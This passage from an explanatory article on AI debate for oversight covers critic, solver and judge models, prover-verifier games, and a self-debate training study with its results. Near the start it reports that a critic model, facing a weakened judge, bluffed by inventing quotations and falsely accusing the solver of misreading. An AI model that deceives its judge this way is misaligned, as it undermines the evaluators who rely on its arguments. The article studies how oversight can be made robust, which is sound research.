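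They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic now bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question. This judge's verdicts got worse sooner than the standard judge's, but letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the standard judge. In the calculation above, bluffing raises b, and a rebuttal can lower it again.

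In another experiment, a critic learned to label solutions correctly when researchers rewarded it for doing so. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic or hard to change. A capable critic is therefore not enough if the judge can't recognise a good objection.

### Solutions written to be checked

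A developer can also train the solver to write answers that a judge can evaluate with less help. Elasky and colleagues briefly describe one such method, the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and others (2024). A strong model, the prover, learns over several rounds to write solutions that a small model, the verifier, can evaluate. Unlike debate, this training is meant to make reasoning legible and doesn't directly reward true conclusions.

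A tidy layout alone does not make solutions checkable. Kenton and colleagues asked their solver for short numbered steps so that the judge could examine each in turn, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. Legibility also helps little when an answer has no steps, as with a date of birth, because a judge can understand the claim without having any idea whether it is true.

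### A model that argues with itself

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) uses one model as solver, critic and judge. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, rules on that argument and then gives a final answer. Training rewards the first answer, the ruling and the final answer, and penalises the model for abandoning a right answer or refusing a valid correction. The method teaches a model to handle objections, but it doesn't replace a verifier because all these rewards come from an answer key.

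Before training, the models gave up correct answers too easily when challenged. When Qwen3-8B was right and its challenger wrong, it ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time before training and 88.9% after. But when the challenger was right and Qwen3-8B wrong, that share fell from 84.1% to 53.3%, so training had made the model less likely to change its answer in either case. Abbasloo and Cheng show that training did more than make the models resist objections. Given the same first answers and the same outside objections, the trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B ended up right 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the originals.

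In training, objections from a larger model were no more useful to Qwen3-8B than its own. They raised its average accuracy under challenge by 5.1 points across nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 points for its own objections. Objections unrelated to the particular answer raised it by 2.7 points.

The trained models achieved only about a third of the improvement that perfect rulings would have given. Abbasloo and Cheng attribute part of the shortfall to the judge, arguing that no model can rule correctly on a question it is incapable of getting right. They did not test this explanation, and it is too strong as a general rule. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight alone, yet a critic improved its verdicts by 14 points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the same model also often recognised correct repairs that it couldn't make itself.

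### What the judge still has to know

Debate changes what the judge has to check. To verify a puzzle solution alone, Gemini 3 Flash has to find the rule behind the puzzle. If a critic points out that the proposed rule fails on one of the examples, the judge only has to compare that example with the rule. Similarly, if the critic names an input that breaks a program, the judge only has to check that input. Debate therefore requires less competence than verifying alone, but the judge must still be able to settle the final point in dispute.

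A debate about maritime law might end in a dispute over how to read an exception in a statute, which a judge without legal training still can't settle. The tasks in these training experiments are easier to judge, but Kenton and colleagues note that a flawed solution can reach the right answer, and a judge who spots the flaw may then have to solve the problem anyway.

Popular misconceptions are harder still. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. Suppose the model says that Viking warriors wore horned helmets. A critic could quote a museum's account of the helmets archaeologists have found, and a judge who can confirm the quotation and trusts the museum might change their mind. But if the critic and the solver are the same model, and it learned the misconception in pre-training, the critic has no sound objection. In the calculation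 above, d is zero for that claim, so even an excellent judge of arguments learns nothing from the debate.

A critic from another family of models might not share the error. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed outside critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. A developer who wants an independent critic may therefore have to train two models together.
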